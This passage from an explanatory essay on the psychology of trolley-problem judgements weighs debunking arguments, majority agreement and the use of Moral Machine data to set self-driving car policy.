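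Greene's defenders could say that the emotional resistance appears in I instead of N, which would explain why distraction and personal questions both raise I. But then happiness should lower I, by dampening the emotional reaction to harming someone. In one set of experiments, it lowered N and left I unchanged. Greene's defenders would have to attribute I to emotion in some experiments and N to emotion in others.

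This is a good objection, but it depends on a disputed model. When prohibitions are stricter than duties to rescue, the parameter I can include part of the constraint on killing. Distraction may therefore have strengthened the constraint itself, which is closer to what Greene would expect. That still wouldn't explain why the parameter C stayed the same.

Even if utilitarian judgements came from conscious reasoning, this wouldn't make them correct. Reasoning needs premises, and the conclusion that one should push depends on the premise that only the outcome matters. Nor is a judgement refuted by the kind of people who accept it. Bartels and Pizarro say that the link between endorsing sacrifice and psychopathic traits can't settle whether utilitarianism is true.

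### Whether agreement justifies the constraint

Even if the debunking argument fails, the fact that people nearly everywhere share the constraint doesn't show that it is right. In all 42 countries, fewer people would push the man than throw the switch. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker compare inferring what is right from such facts with arguing that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. Adding the premise that whatever most people accept is right would make the inference valid, but that premise would have justified slavery wherever most people condoned it.

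Majority opinion is also unstable. If the majority were always right, the push would be wrong according to Hauser and colleagues' data but right according to the 42-country data, where a narrow majority accepted it. Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018), in *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?*, found that younger people are more accepting of sacrifices. A recent sample was also more accepting than an earlier sample of the same age, so people don't simply grow out of this view. A constraint based on majority opinion could therefore stop applying as one generation replaced another.

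Philosophers who appeal to intuitions rarely argue from how many people share them. Kahane explains that Foot and Thomson meant their cases as thought experiments with fairly easy answers, and that the hard part was finding a principle that made sense of those answers. On this method, a confident judgement about the footbridge supports a principle roughly as an observation supports a scientific theory. Other judgements can outweigh it, and a principle gains support by explaining many judgements. Agreement between people makes a personal quirk less likely, but it can't rule out a bias that everybody shares.

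This method and debunking both require knowing which features of the case produce the judgement. If people refuse to push only because they would have to use their muscles, even a deontologist should discount the refusal. If they refuse because the plan uses the victim, their refusal is some evidence for a principle against using people, unless there is a separate reason to distrust it.

A fitted model can show how much each feature contributes to people's choices. In Hauser and colleagues' data, the best-matched pair of cases suggests that intention accounts for only about a fifth of the difference between the switch and the footbridge. A philosopher who cited the whole difference as support for the doctrine of double effect would exaggerate the evidence roughly fivefold. But the model can't show that intention matters morally and muscular force doesn't. The philosopher has to supply that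 judgement, as the debunker did in the second premise.

Learning where a judgement came from also doesn't discredit it by itself. On Cushman's theory, people dislike pushing because pushing has usually ended badly. A utilitarian can say that this learned dislike misleads us in the rare case where a push saves five lives, while a deontologist can say that experience has taught us to notice when we are wronging someone. The theory is consistent with both views, so anyone who wants to debunk the judgement needs a further reason to think that people would have reached it even if it were false.

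She also has to avoid debunking too much. If having a psychological cause were enough to discredit an intuition, she could not rely on her own intuitions that muscular force is irrelevant and that everybody's welfare counts equally, and her argument would have no moral premises left.

### From choice data to policy

Agrawal and colleagues' data are about self-driving cars, which raises the question of whether manufacturers should build the fitted weights into real ones. Taken at face value, the comparison model's weights for age would make a car keep going and kill four old men rather than swerve into one girl. The exact ratio is unreliable, but respondents' preference for the young was very strong. They also favoured people of higher status, so a car using these weights would have to guess from someone's appearance whether he was a doctor or homeless.

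The German commission that ruled out distinctions based on age in 2017 also ruled out distinctions based on sex, physical or mental constitution, or any other personal feature in unavoidable accidents. Under its rules, programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. But people who help to create the risks of driving may not sacrifice people who are not involved, which is something like a constraint on killing bystanders.

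The Moral Machine results show that many people would choose differently from the commission in a hypothetical crash. This doesn't refute the commission, which was answering a question about what is right. It also doesn't establish that the public would oppose the commission's rules, since nearly everyone in Bigman and Gray's study chose equal treatment for men and women when it was an option.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker point out another problem with deriving policy directly from such data. If a culture placed less value on members of an ethnic minority, the weights fitted to its people's choices would reflect that, and so would the decisions of cars that used those weights. The designers of the Moral Machine avoided this by leaving out race and ethnicity. But that was an ethical choice, and it means the weights aren't a complete record of people's preferences. Once designers have rejected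 some preferences on moral grounds, they need to explain why they keep the ones for age and status.

Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues built a system that combines people's preferences from the Moral Machine data with a sophisticated voting rule, and said that it could make "credible" decisions. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker note that credible decisions aren't the same as ethical ones, since the system's inputs are still facts about what people prefer.

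A government could still have a good reason to consult the data. People have to share the roads with these cars, and a policy that most people found outrageous might be illegitimate or fail. If that is its reason, the government should ask people about the policy itself, include impartial rules among the options, and decide separately which preferences it will act on.

Deleting the weights for age, sex and status from a fitted model would not be enough to make it suitable for a car that ignores such features. The penalty for swerving also depended on who was in danger, perhaps partly because some respondents stayed on course to avoid choosing between victims by sex or fitness. They would not have that reason if the car ignored those features, so none of the fitted penalties would necessarily be right for it.

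People may also apply a different constraint to those who program a machine. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train that could be diverted from four miners onto one. The share who said that diverting it was permissible was 71.1% for both a repairman and a robot. For the robot, the share fell to 61.8% when the story mentioned that engineers had programmed it, and 62.9% thought the engineers could permissibly program it to divert the train. The difference between the engineers and the repairman was of borderline statistical significance, so it needs replication. Chen and Xie suggest that programming turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, or that people object to giving a machine such a decision at all. Moral Machine respondents chose what the car should do without any mention of its programmers, so they may have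 accepted swerves that they would not want an engineer to write into the software.
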